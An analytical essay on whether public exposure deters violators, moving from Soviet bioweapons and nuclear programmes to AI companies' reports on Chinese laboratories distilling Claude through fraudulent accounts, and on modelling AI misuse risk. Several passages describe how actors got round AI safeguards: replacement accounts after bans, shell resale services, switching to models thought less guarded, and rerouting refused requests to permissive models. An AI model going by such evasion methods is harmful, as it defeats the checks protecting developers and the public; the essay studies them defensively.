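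Gorbachev's government admitted nothing, but it let Western experts visit four institutes in January 1991. The experts found equipment that made little sense for civilian research, and their hosts would not explain it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he drafted an order for Gorbachev that would end the offensive work, and that a colleague added a paragraph keeping the institutes ready to resume production.

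Mirror-imaging helped to keep the programme going. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet officials commonly assumed that this was a lie because their own government would have lied. Alibek says he thought so too until December 1991, when he toured American sites on a reciprocal visit and found no programme. An official who thinks his rival is cheating will see stopping as dangerous, and having his own programme exposed does not change that belief.

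After the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, banned work on biological weapons in April 1992. The following month he acknowledged that the military had caused the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. But Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, so outsiders can't be sure how much of the work stopped.

### When publicity makes compliance worse

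Thatcher and Bush kept quiet for diplomatic reasons. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argue that a government may also have to keep quiet to protect the rule that someone has broken. States obey an arms treaty partly because they think others are obeying it. When they learn of a violation, they realise the treaty is weaker than they thought, and the violator's neighbours may decide they need the same weapon. If nobody can punish the violator, publicity mostly shows other states that cheating works. Carnegie and Carson find support in how American governments dealt with secret nuclear programmes.

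US policy toward Israel fits the argument. In 1969 Henry Kissinger advised President Nixon that, if the United States couldn't stop Israel from having nuclear weapons, it should at least keep them from becoming an established international fact. He worried about how the Arab states and the Soviet Union would respond. Israel has still not acknowledged its weapons.

Staying silent about a violation is sometimes better than exposing it. Suppose country A is secretly building a bomb, and B and C would each build one if they learned that A was getting away with it. There is one violator if A is not exposed, but exposure leads to none if A stops and three if it does not. If s is the chance that exposure stops A, the average number of violators after exposure is 3(1 − s), which is less than one only when s is above two-thirds. Very few of the exposures in this section had that high a chance of success.

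The usual argument for publicity is that secrets come out anyway. Suppose there is an even chance that B and C will find out about A too late for anyone to stop it. Silence then leads to two violators on average, and publicity is better if s, the chance that it stops A, is above one-third. Governments also need publicity to organise a punishment. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Exposure alone did not stop Iran, which was enriching uranium there by early 2012. But it helped to win Russian support for the United Nations sanctions of 2010, and in 2015 Iran agreed to stop enriching at the site. It resumed in 2019, after the United States had left the agreement.

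In their later work, Carnegie and Carson suggest a middle course: governments can pass intelligence in confidence to an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can then press the violator privately. Quiet pressure succeeded with Taiwan in 1988 but achieved much less with the Soviet Union in 1990. In the Taiwan case, a nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence of a weapons programme, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved.

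There is a similar but milder disagreement about hacking. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* uses data on attributions from 2000 to 2023 to argue that repeated accusations can build a common practice of signalling disapproval. Egloff warns that a steady stream of accusations also gives the public a distorted idea of how common such attacks are, and Naumaan's remark that espionage is now "just what states do" suggests hackers may be drawing a similar lesson. Both effects could be happening at once, and a count of attributions can't separate them.

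### What separated those that stopped

Libya in 2003 and Taiwan in 1988 gave up their weapons programmes, and Iran gave up most of its work on weapons design. In each case, the governments that exposed the work had strong leverage. Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence, Libya wanted to end the isolation of its oil industry and its diplomats, and Iran wanted to avoid sanctions and perhaps an invasion. Of the states accused of hacking, China had the most trade to lose and changed its behaviour most. Other governments had little left to take away from North Korea.

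It also mattered whether the state could reach its goal some other way. China could move its spies to another agency, and Iran could keep enriching uranium, which largely preserved its option to build a bomb later. In both cases the exposed part of the work ended or shrank and the rest continued. An assessor predicting a government's response to exposure should probably ask what alternatives it has before asking how embarrassed it will be.

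These comparisons rest on a handful of cases, and the invasion of Iraq overlapped with all three nuclear decisions of 2003. The cases are also unrepresentative. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that states which depend heavily on the United States can foresee its sanctions and so never start a weapons programme. The states that do start one are disproportionately those that expect to withstand the pressure, so looking only at known programmes makes pressure seem less effective than it is. Taylor similarly warns that governments often settle spying cases privately. If a private complaint makes the other side stop, the case may never become public.

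On the other hand, some apparent successes will be groups that changed their names, as the histories of OilRig and APT10 suggest. The two errors have opposite effects, and no one knows which is larger.

Trends over time are no better as evidence. A chapter in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) takes the rising number of serious incidents as a sign that attribution is not working. But incidents might have risen faster without it, and governments have also become better at detecting them.

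A fairer test would compare exposed groups with similar ones that nobody exposed. The closest to this was an accidental comparison in 2013, when Mandiant published its report on APT1 while tracking more than twenty other groups. Three months later, Mandiant said the report had not directly affected those groups, according to CRN's *Mandiant*. APT1's activity fell while theirs did not, which is good evidence that exposure caused the fall.

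Even this comparison could mislead if the Chinese government moved work from one unit to another. Suppose APT1 made 10 fewer break-ins after the report, while other Chinese groups took over some of its targets and made 6 more. Comparing APT1 with the other groups would suggest that the report reduced break-ins by 16, but the total across all Chinese groups would have fallen by only 4. A company protecting its own network needs the second number. Measuring it would require counting intrusions by every group working for the same government, including those no one has identified yet.

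## What happened after AI companies named the actors abusing their models

An AI company has a better view of the people abusing its model than a security company has of a hacking group. The abusers' requests reach the AI company's own servers or a partner's, while a security company sees only activity on the networks it monitors. An AI company can both publish what it finds and close the accounts, so its reports allow some comparison between the effects of exposing actors and of denying them access. However, it has a stake in what it reports, since the actors it names are often its competitors.

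### Illicit distillation

Distillation is a common way of training an AI model, in which developers collect a strong "teacher" model's answers to their questions and train a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. Companies openly do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They particularly value the reasoning that a teacher writes out before it answers, because it shows the student how to work through a problem. Distillation becomes illicit when a company covertly gathers another company's outputs without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that wants Claude's answers has to hide its identity, which makes it a misuse actor as well as a rival developer.

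Such accusations go back at least to the release of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning that OpenAI's models did not normally show to users. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which named DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the campaigns with high confidence, based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

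### Before and after February 2026

Seven months later, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the three it had already named.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
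| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | – |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given | – |

Anthropic gave no time periods for the February counts, so the two columns don't directly show growth. DeepSeek made about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, a rate that would have matched its February count in a little over four hours. Moonshot averaged about 250,000 a day from May to July and would have needed two weeks to match its own. If each company's earlier campaign lasted longer than these times, both were using Claude faster after Anthropic named them. This is likely for Moonshot, since Anthropic described an earlier and a later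 phase of its first campaign. It is close to certain for DeepSeek, if the counts are right.

Better detection could account for part of the increase. If each February count covers 30 days, DeepSeek's detected daily traffic rose about 170-fold and Moonshot's a little more than twofold. If neither company had changed its behaviour, Anthropic would have been detecting at most 45 per cent of Moonshot's traffic in February, which is easy to believe, and at most 0.6 per cent of DeepSeek's. The DeepSeek figure is harder to believe but still possible, because Anthropic tries to link whole networks of accounts to one organisation, and a single new link can add millions of exchanges to a company's total. The DeepSeek fortnight may also have been unusually busy.

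Moonshot released one major model in January 2026 and the next, Kimi K3, in July, so Anthropic's second count covers the months before a launch, when a laboratory probably needs the most training data. Moonshot's traffic might have risen just as much if Anthropic had published nothing. Alibaba, which the February post did not name, might have served as a comparison, but there is no earlier count for it. Anthropic could produce one by running its current detection methods on traffic from January 2026, if it still has the records.

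MiniMax's response is harder to determine. Anthropic says the company set up a service through a shell company to sell access to American models, without disclosing the connection. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic reasonably infers that the service's purpose is to collect customers' exchanges for training. But Anthropic does not say when the service began, and if it existed before February, it was not a response to exposure.

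The evidence shows that public naming did not make these companies stop. It can't show whether naming slowed them, because no one knows how much they would have collected if they hadn't been named.

Part of the explanation may be that they had little to hide. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, many of which openly describe training on American models' output. Alibaba's researchers published a paper in April 2025 about using OpenAI's models to write training material for its Qwen models. Only the false accounts were secret. In the decision rule, L is therefore small for a company named for distillation. Being named is perhaps even free advertising, since buyers learn that a cheap model was trained on an expensive one.

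### The replies from companies and governments

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and a sixth company, StepFun. They said the activity had begun by late 2024 and had gone on "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a weaker charge than government direction, and "likely" leaves even the awareness uncertain.

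The advisory widens the evidence beyond Anthropic by listing Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's models as targets along with Claude. It is not fully independent, though, because the agencies probably relied in part on what the companies told them, and Washington has its own dispute with Beijing over AI. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) also reports the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million figure for training a model leaves out the true cost of the data it took from others.

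The accused companies have mostly said little. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its design. That could be true even if the company had also collected Claude's answers. Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about its research, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's claims.

According to Reuters, when American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July, the regulators defended it as a standard technique, much as Iran had defended uranium enrichment. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. Beijing also has a policy reason to resist, because in January eight Chinese agencies published guidance that encourages distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into factories, though it does not tell anyone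 to use American models.

One small sign suggests the pressure had an effect. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. Companies that didn't fear the consequences would have less reason to ask. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions and trade blacklisting for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Those penalties would raise L far more than another report could.

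Lawfare (2026), an American publication on law and security, doubted that Washington had enough leverage over China's AI industry, or would risk damaging relations with Beijing to use it. The American measures in November dealt with chips. A rule in force from 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to rent large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips abroad. The Commerce Department also blacklisted Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, over suspected chip smuggling (Hindustan Times, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*). Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and promised to fight it. A Chinese laboratory could conclude that the US has so far only threatened to punish distillation, or that the chip rules are the punishment.

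How far the companies will go also depends on how much distillation is worth to them, and observers disagree about that. The agencies describe it as the core of these companies' strategy, and an American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people who know the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* argues that the distillation in Anthropic's early numbers was too small to have had much effect, and was probably for setting up a model or running a minor experiment. The disagreement affects how to judge the companies' risk tolerance. If distillation is worth a great deal, companies with ordinary risk tolerance would continue after exposure. If it is worth little, they continue because exposure harms them even less, or because they are unusually bold.

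### Closed accounts and better-guarded models

Anthropic also cut off access, and the companies' reactions were fast and visible. Alibaba had been working through two main pools of fake accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second, so the ban probably didn't delay it much. Its campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, the largest that Anthropic has measured.

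Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy the computer-security skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up on it. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic says they chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Zhipu still got much of what it wanted. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, an American government centre later assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable model for cyber operations among those whose weights anyone can download.

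These companies react to opportunities as fast as to obstacles. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's first campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A firm that can switch targets that quickly can also abandon a blocked one within a day. By contrast, there is no known date on which any of these companies visibly changed course because of a publication.

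On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger success, saying that new safeguards had cut the reasoning distillers extracted from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and on some days the remaining extraction was too small to measure. Anthropic credits a classifier, a program that recognises and blocks extraction attempts, along with limits on repeat offenders and on moving reasoning between accounts. Its support pages show that it has since extended one of these protections from new accounts to all accounts on its newest models.

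The figure covers only Claude's reasoning, which distillers value most, and leaves out Claude's ordinary answers, which they can also train on. It also covers only Anthropic's own platform, although distillers spread their traffic over other companies' clouds and models. And Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If a company found a method that the classifier missed, the measured total would fall even if extraction continued. APT1's silence in 2013 may also have reflected a switch to methods that went undetected.

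The agencies' advisory and Anthropic's second report both appeared in September, so fear of sanctions could have contributed to the decline. Anthropic's daily figures would help to separate that effect from the classifier's, because a sharp drop on the day the classifier went live would be hard to attribute to a press release. Anthropic is cautious about how long the effect will last. It expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat the new defences, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

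The best outside support comes from the targeted companies. In late November people familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, had missed its planned November release, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The same report, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), says Moonshot slowed for similar reasons. The APT1 case lacked this kind of account of the effect from inside the target. But the sources are anonymous, and people at a company that is running late may prefer to blame American defences over their own engineering. Z.ai also released an improved version of an existing model that week, so it still had something to sell.

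If the reports are right, denying access achieved something in a few months that two years of accusations had not, but it had greater drawbacks. Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic (a token is a word or part of a word), that some honest developers had to rework their software, and that the filters may wrongly block up to one legitimate request in a thousand. Anthropic had already barred companies under Chinese ownership, wherever they were, in September 2025, and expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Within hours a competitor, Zhipu, was offering those customers a kit for switching to its own model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*.

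### The customers' secrets

Anthropic found in September that some of the laboratories had been sending it their own customers' data. Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some requests to Claude, returned its answers as though their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Xiaomi answered customers with its own model but later replayed their conversations through Claude.

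The forwarded material included surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu, which a user probably linked to the Chinese army had asked Moonshot's model to analyse. DeepSeek forwarded working passwords for a Russian government database, which came from someone handling data for an agency tied to the defence ministry. It also forwarded requests from engineers building a case system for a Chinese police bureau. All of this went to a US company that openly supports restrictions on Chinese AI.

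The laboratories may have known this and accepted the risk, and they certainly could have known. If one request in 10,000 contained something a government would want to keep secret, Moonshot's ten days would have included about 30 such requests. That rate is hypothetical but modest. Anthropic had also said publicly in February that it could trace accounts to individual employees of DeepSeek and Moonshot, so neither company had much reason to think its traffic was anonymous.

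Inattention explains the details better. The engineers who built the forwarding system may never have asked what was in the requests. DeepSeek chose which requests to forward partly by the customer's coding software, which has nothing to do with how sensitive the contents were. The companies took care to hide their own identities but left customers' names, email addresses and passwords in the text. A laboratory that had weighed the danger of handing army and police material to an American company would surely have filtered out the most obvious cases, if only to protect itself from its own government.

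The customers also bore most of the harm. A team under pressure to improve its model may gamble with other people's losses without any liking for risk, like the leader in Downs and Rocke's losing war. The episode is therefore a doubtful basis for predicting, for example, whether DeepSeek would release a dangerous model. It is decent evidence of weak internal controls, which could matter as much as boldness, because a company that doesn't check where its data goes may not check other things either.

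Exposure may have more effect on the forwarding than it did on distillation. Being caught learning from Claude does a Chinese company little harm with its customers, but a police bureau or a state-owned manufacturer has good reason to leave a supplier that sends its files to America, and the Chinese government has reason to punish that supplier. So L is much larger for the forwarding than for distillation, and the decision rule predicts that the forwarding will stop sooner. Publication also has a drawback for the American side. While the forwarding went on, an American company could see some of what Chinese and Russian officials were asking their AI systems to do, and it has now revealed this to them.

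All these examples come from Anthropic, which chose them and has not published the underlying records. The companies' customers could fairly easily investigate the general charge, so Anthropic has some reason not to exaggerate it.

### Other users who came back

Less ambitious misuse actors also return. OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations since 2024, and some operations appear more than once. It banned accounts belonging to an Iranian operation, Storm-2035, in August 2024, and reported closing another set in June 2025. A Russian operation known as Stop News appeared in its reports in October 2024 and again a year later, when the operators were using ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other companies' video generators. Storm-2035 had attracted little attention from real readers when OpenAI first caught it, so it had hardly any audience to lose, and new accounts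 cost almost nothing. The reports include only the returns OpenAI noticed, so readers can't tell whether the other operations gave up or came back without being recognised.

A method can also spread after the group that devised it has lost its access. In November 2025 Anthropic described a group, which it believed worked for the Chinese state, that had used Claude to carry out most steps of a hacking campaign with little human direction. By September 2026 it was finding the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. The November report may have contributed, a risk Naumaan raised when she described hackers copying an exposed group's technique. But publicly available software, some of it older than the report, now does much of the same work, and attackers with capable models would probably have arrived at the idea themselves. Anthropic also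 says it picks its most notable and novel cases for publication, so its sample probably overstates how common the method is.

One of the September cases suggests that exposure may become less effective against hackers in general. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian group APT29, which did not pause after exposure, according to the Columbia students. The group had set up AI agents to rework its malicious software automatically whenever a security product recognised it. APT1 recovered slowly in 2013 mainly because it had to do such work by hand. If AI reduces that work to hours, publishing a description of an attacker's tools disrupts the attacker much less. Anthropic makes this claim only "in theory", and hackers still have to replace servers, stolen passwords and people.

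The clearest case of an actor returning after a ban involved biology. In May 2026 Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. It banned the accounts, helped partners shut down the networks that carried the traffic, and alerted other laboratories and governments. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partner services.

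Anthropic did all of this privately and published the case only in September, so the episode is evidence about the effect of cutting off access, but not about the effect of public exposure. The operator's persistence isn't good evidence of hostile intent. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of rival states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. People will go to some trouble to regain a tool they use for legitimate work, and a platform with paying customers has a commercial reason to do the same.

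In the biology cases, blocking dangerous answers worked better than closing accounts, which failed within days. When Claude refused a request, the platform's developer had to send it to another company's more permissive model. Another researcher, working on bird flu from a country that Anthropic does not serve, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks but used only its weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical. Anthropic concludes that its safeguards on stronger models forced the researcher to use weaker ones. That is plausible, although a scientist who mostly wanted editing and data analysis might have chosen a cheaper model anyway.

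## How misuse risk estimates represent attackers

Refusing requests and closing accounts costs an AI company money and inconveniences honest customers, so the company wants to know how much harm these measures prevent. Analysts usually estimate the harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the fraction of attempts that succeed and the damage each successful attempt does. The first two numbers depend on what attackers decide to do, which nobody can measure in a laboratory test.

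### From a scenario to a damage figure

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this calculation for hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Many of them work at SaferAI, a French non-profit. They combined types of attacker, target and method into nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs. They left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so it is not very surprising that AI raises the risk in most of the nine.

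In one scenario, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million breaks into companies of 75 to 250 employees, copies and encrypts their files, and demands a ransom. The table gives a simplified version of the estimate without AI. Two of its figures are invented, and the others come from Murray and colleagues.

| Input | Figure |
|---|---|
| Gangs of this kind | 200 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 10 (invented) |
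| Chance of getting into the network | 60% |
| Chance of running software there | 50% |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Chance of encrypting the files | 80% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% |
| Average ransom | $100,000 |
| Cost of recovery | $500,000 (invented) |

The gang has to succeed at every step up to encryption, so the five chances multiply to about 11 per cent. The 200 gangs make 2,000 attempts a year and succeed about 218 times. Each success costs the victim $500,000 to repair plus, on average, 30 per cent of $100,000, or $530,000 in all. The yearly total is about $116 million.

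The formula multiplies its factors, so small increases compound. If AI raised the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, the chance of success and the harm per success by a fifth each, the expected harm would slightly more than double.

### Where the numbers come from

Murray and colleagues based their figures for attacks without AI on press reports, police and government publications and security companies' statistics, mostly from the previous two or three years. These sources are incomplete because attackers publicise their successes but not their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. A security expert reviewed each scenario.

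To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked security experts to imagine an AI that could solve a particular problem from one of two standard tests of hacking skill. The experts estimated how many gangs would then attack, how often, and how successfully. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. They gave estimates, discussed them and estimated again. Because this process takes weeks or months, the researchers used it only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts, and one human checked its answers for implausible values.

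In the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans also disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, which limits how far apart two people's estimates can be. But the number of gangs and the number of attempts also depend more on attackers' choices than the other inputs do, and a hacking test provides little information about those choices.

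With the AI of autumn 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing (fraudulent emails). No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios. Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that these AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

Part of the fall is probably an artefact. For quantities, the researchers averaged the lowest plausible value a, the best guess m and the highest plausible value b as (a + 4m + b) / 6. Suppose the figures without AI are 0, 10 and 80, which average 20. If a simulated expert then raises the best guess to 12 but narrows the range to 5 to 25, the average falls to 13, as if AI hindered the attacker, although the expert thinks it helps. Murray and colleagues noticed the narrower ranges and advise against using their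 exact numbers for decisions.

The formula has no term for fear of being caught, but that fear still affected the estimates. The human experts agreed that AI could automate much of a gang's work, but wondered whether the gang would want to make so many more attacks or would consider it too risky. The paper describes this as "hard to take into account". The simulated experts listed risk tolerance among the barriers to new criminals, and said that the risk of police detection could lead gangs to limit their attempts. So each expert made an unstated assumption about how cautious criminals are and included it in another number. If the police became twice as effective, nobody could update the estimate without asking all the experts again.

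It is also a mistake to assume that attackers will use whatever works. In January 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a test score can't show how often attackers will adopt a tool. Chatbots wrote good phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. An industry group's phishing count dropped suddenly when a provider of free web addresses closed, which suggests that writing emails was never the main obstacle. Attackers have taken up AI more widely since then, but the argument still applies to each new capability, because attackers may take years to adopt it or never need it.

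### Sorting attackers by capacity

Murray and colleagues took their attacker types from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. RAND was studying the theft of trained models and sorted operations into five levels of operational capacity (OC).

| Level | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
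| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The OC levels describe operations, so the same intelligence service can run one operation at OC4 and another at OC5. The budget therefore partly reflects how much the sponsor wants the result, but not what the sponsor would lose by being discovered. A gang in a country that extradites hackers and a gang in a country that protects them can both be OC3, although only the first gang's members would risk prison if a published report named them.

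Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, offers a finer scheme that describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, equipment, money and time horizon. Each has four or five tiers, which allows 12,500 profiles. The paper, a master's project from Tsinghua University in Beijing, is written mainly for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled after release.

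One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone in a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and has been planning for months. Another is a group of five criminals who have rented servers and up to $1 million, and are willing to spend a week on an attack. The researcher already knows the biology and would mostly want help with planning, while the criminals need the AI to supply knowledge about their target. A test designed for one would therefore reveal little about the other, even though a company might call both "moderately capable".

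Company policies are much vaguer. Zhang reviewed the policies of twelve AI developers and found phrases such as "low-skilled actor" and "well-resourced" without definitions. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. One of the most specific, from the company Magic, describes a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Nearly all the descriptions concern skill or resources. The phrase "even a determined actor", in the policy of the Emirati company G42, comes about as close as any to describing resolve.

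Zhang deliberately leaves willingness to be caught out of the scheme, having selected attributes by asking which capacities would help someone cause harm with AI. Time horizon is the nearest substitute, since a person who spends six months on a plot is presumably serious about it. However, Zhang bases the tiers for hacking partly on Mandiant's figures for how long intruders stay inside a network before someone detects them, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang calls these figures rough proxies. They count only the time until detection, so a patient group that defenders find within a week looks like a hasty one.

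Risk estimates can reasonably leave out attackers' fear of being caught, because outsiders can sometimes find out a group's size and budget but can rarely observe how much risk it will accept. A developer about to release a model permanently may also prefer to assume that everyone who can do harm will try, which gives an upper limit on the risk. This assumption is less useful for choosing between safeguards, because deterrents such as reporting users to the police will appear to have no effect. The older MITRE scheme has a category for intent, which could account for this fear.

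### Chance events or choices

Analysts of terrorism had a similar argument two decades ago. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment, covering 28 disease agents. It used an event tree, a diagram of branching steps with a probability for each branch. Engineers use such trees to work out how a nuclear reactor might fail. Experts estimated the probability that terrorists would pick each agent, much as they might estimate the probability that a valve would stick.

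In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), a National Research Council committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the method. The committee wanted models of terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch American defences and pursue their own aims. Unlike equipment that fails, terrorists can read about defences and choose a different target.

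Suppose experts think that terrorists would choose agent A with a probability of 70 per cent and agent B with a probability of 30 per cent, and that A would do 100 units of harm and B 80. The expected harm of an attack is 70 + 24 = 94. A new vaccine cuts the harm from A to 10. If the probabilities stay the same, the expected harm falls to 7 + 24 = 31, a reduction of two-thirds. If the terrorists hear about the vaccine and switch to B, the expected harm is 80, a reduction of only 15 per cent.

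Ezell and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), replied that no single method was likely to be enough and that probabilistic methods still had a place. This is fair, because an attacker who sees every defence and always picks the best target is as unrealistic as one who, like a valve, does not respond to defences at all. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Brown and Cox identified a deeper problem, which is that an attacker may know things the defender does not. Suppose a defender gives a weapon a 50 per cent chance of working, but the attackers will test it and go ahead only if it works. Any attack that happens will then succeed, so the defender's estimate may be reasonable for the weapon but is too low for the success of an attack.

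Security games are one way to model an attacker who chooses among targets. A defender decides how often to guard each target, and the attacker observes this before picking one. Los Angeles airport began using a program based on a security game in 2007 to randomise its checkpoints and dog patrols. Early versions of these models assumed a perfectly rational attacker. Later ones often use quantal response, a rule from economics under which people choose better options more often but make mistakes. The chance of choosing option i is proportional to exp(λUᵢ), where Uᵢ is the option's value to the attacker and λ measures how reliably he picks the best one. If two targets are worth 2 and 1 to him, he chooses at random when λ is 0, picks the better target 73 per cent of the time when λ is 1, and picks it more than 99 per cent of the time when λ is 5.

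In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) refined this rule by giving separate weights to the reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a guard. They estimated the weights from the choices of people playing an online game, which makes it possible to measure aversion to being caught. But the players risked only small sums, and people may weigh the risk of prison differently.

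Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed in 2009, lets an assessor estimate what an attacker will do without knowing the attacker's values. The assessor writes down the attacker's decision, puts a range on each unknown, and calculates how likely the attacker is to go ahead. For example, an actor who expects to gain 30 before allowing for exposure goes ahead if the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss from it is below 30. The assessor considers any loss from 20 to 100 equally likely. If the chance of exposure is 50 per cent, the actor goes ahead when the loss is below 60, so the probability that he does is one-half. If the chance is 75 per cent, the loss must be below 40, and the probability falls to one-quarter.

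The analyst still has to choose the range by judgement, and a different range would give a different forecast. This method improves on the ransomware estimate because better policing changes the forecast directly, and the record of what exposed groups did can help narrow the range. The attacker may also be guessing what the defender will do, so the analyst has to decide how many rounds of guessing to include.

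### When blocked attackers go elsewhere

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI because people keep finding ways around safeguards. They suggest that later versions could multiply the estimated harm by the chance that an attacker gets access. If a safeguard blocked nine out of ten attackers, the estimate would then fall by nine-tenths. This calculation assumes that every attacker who is refused gives up.

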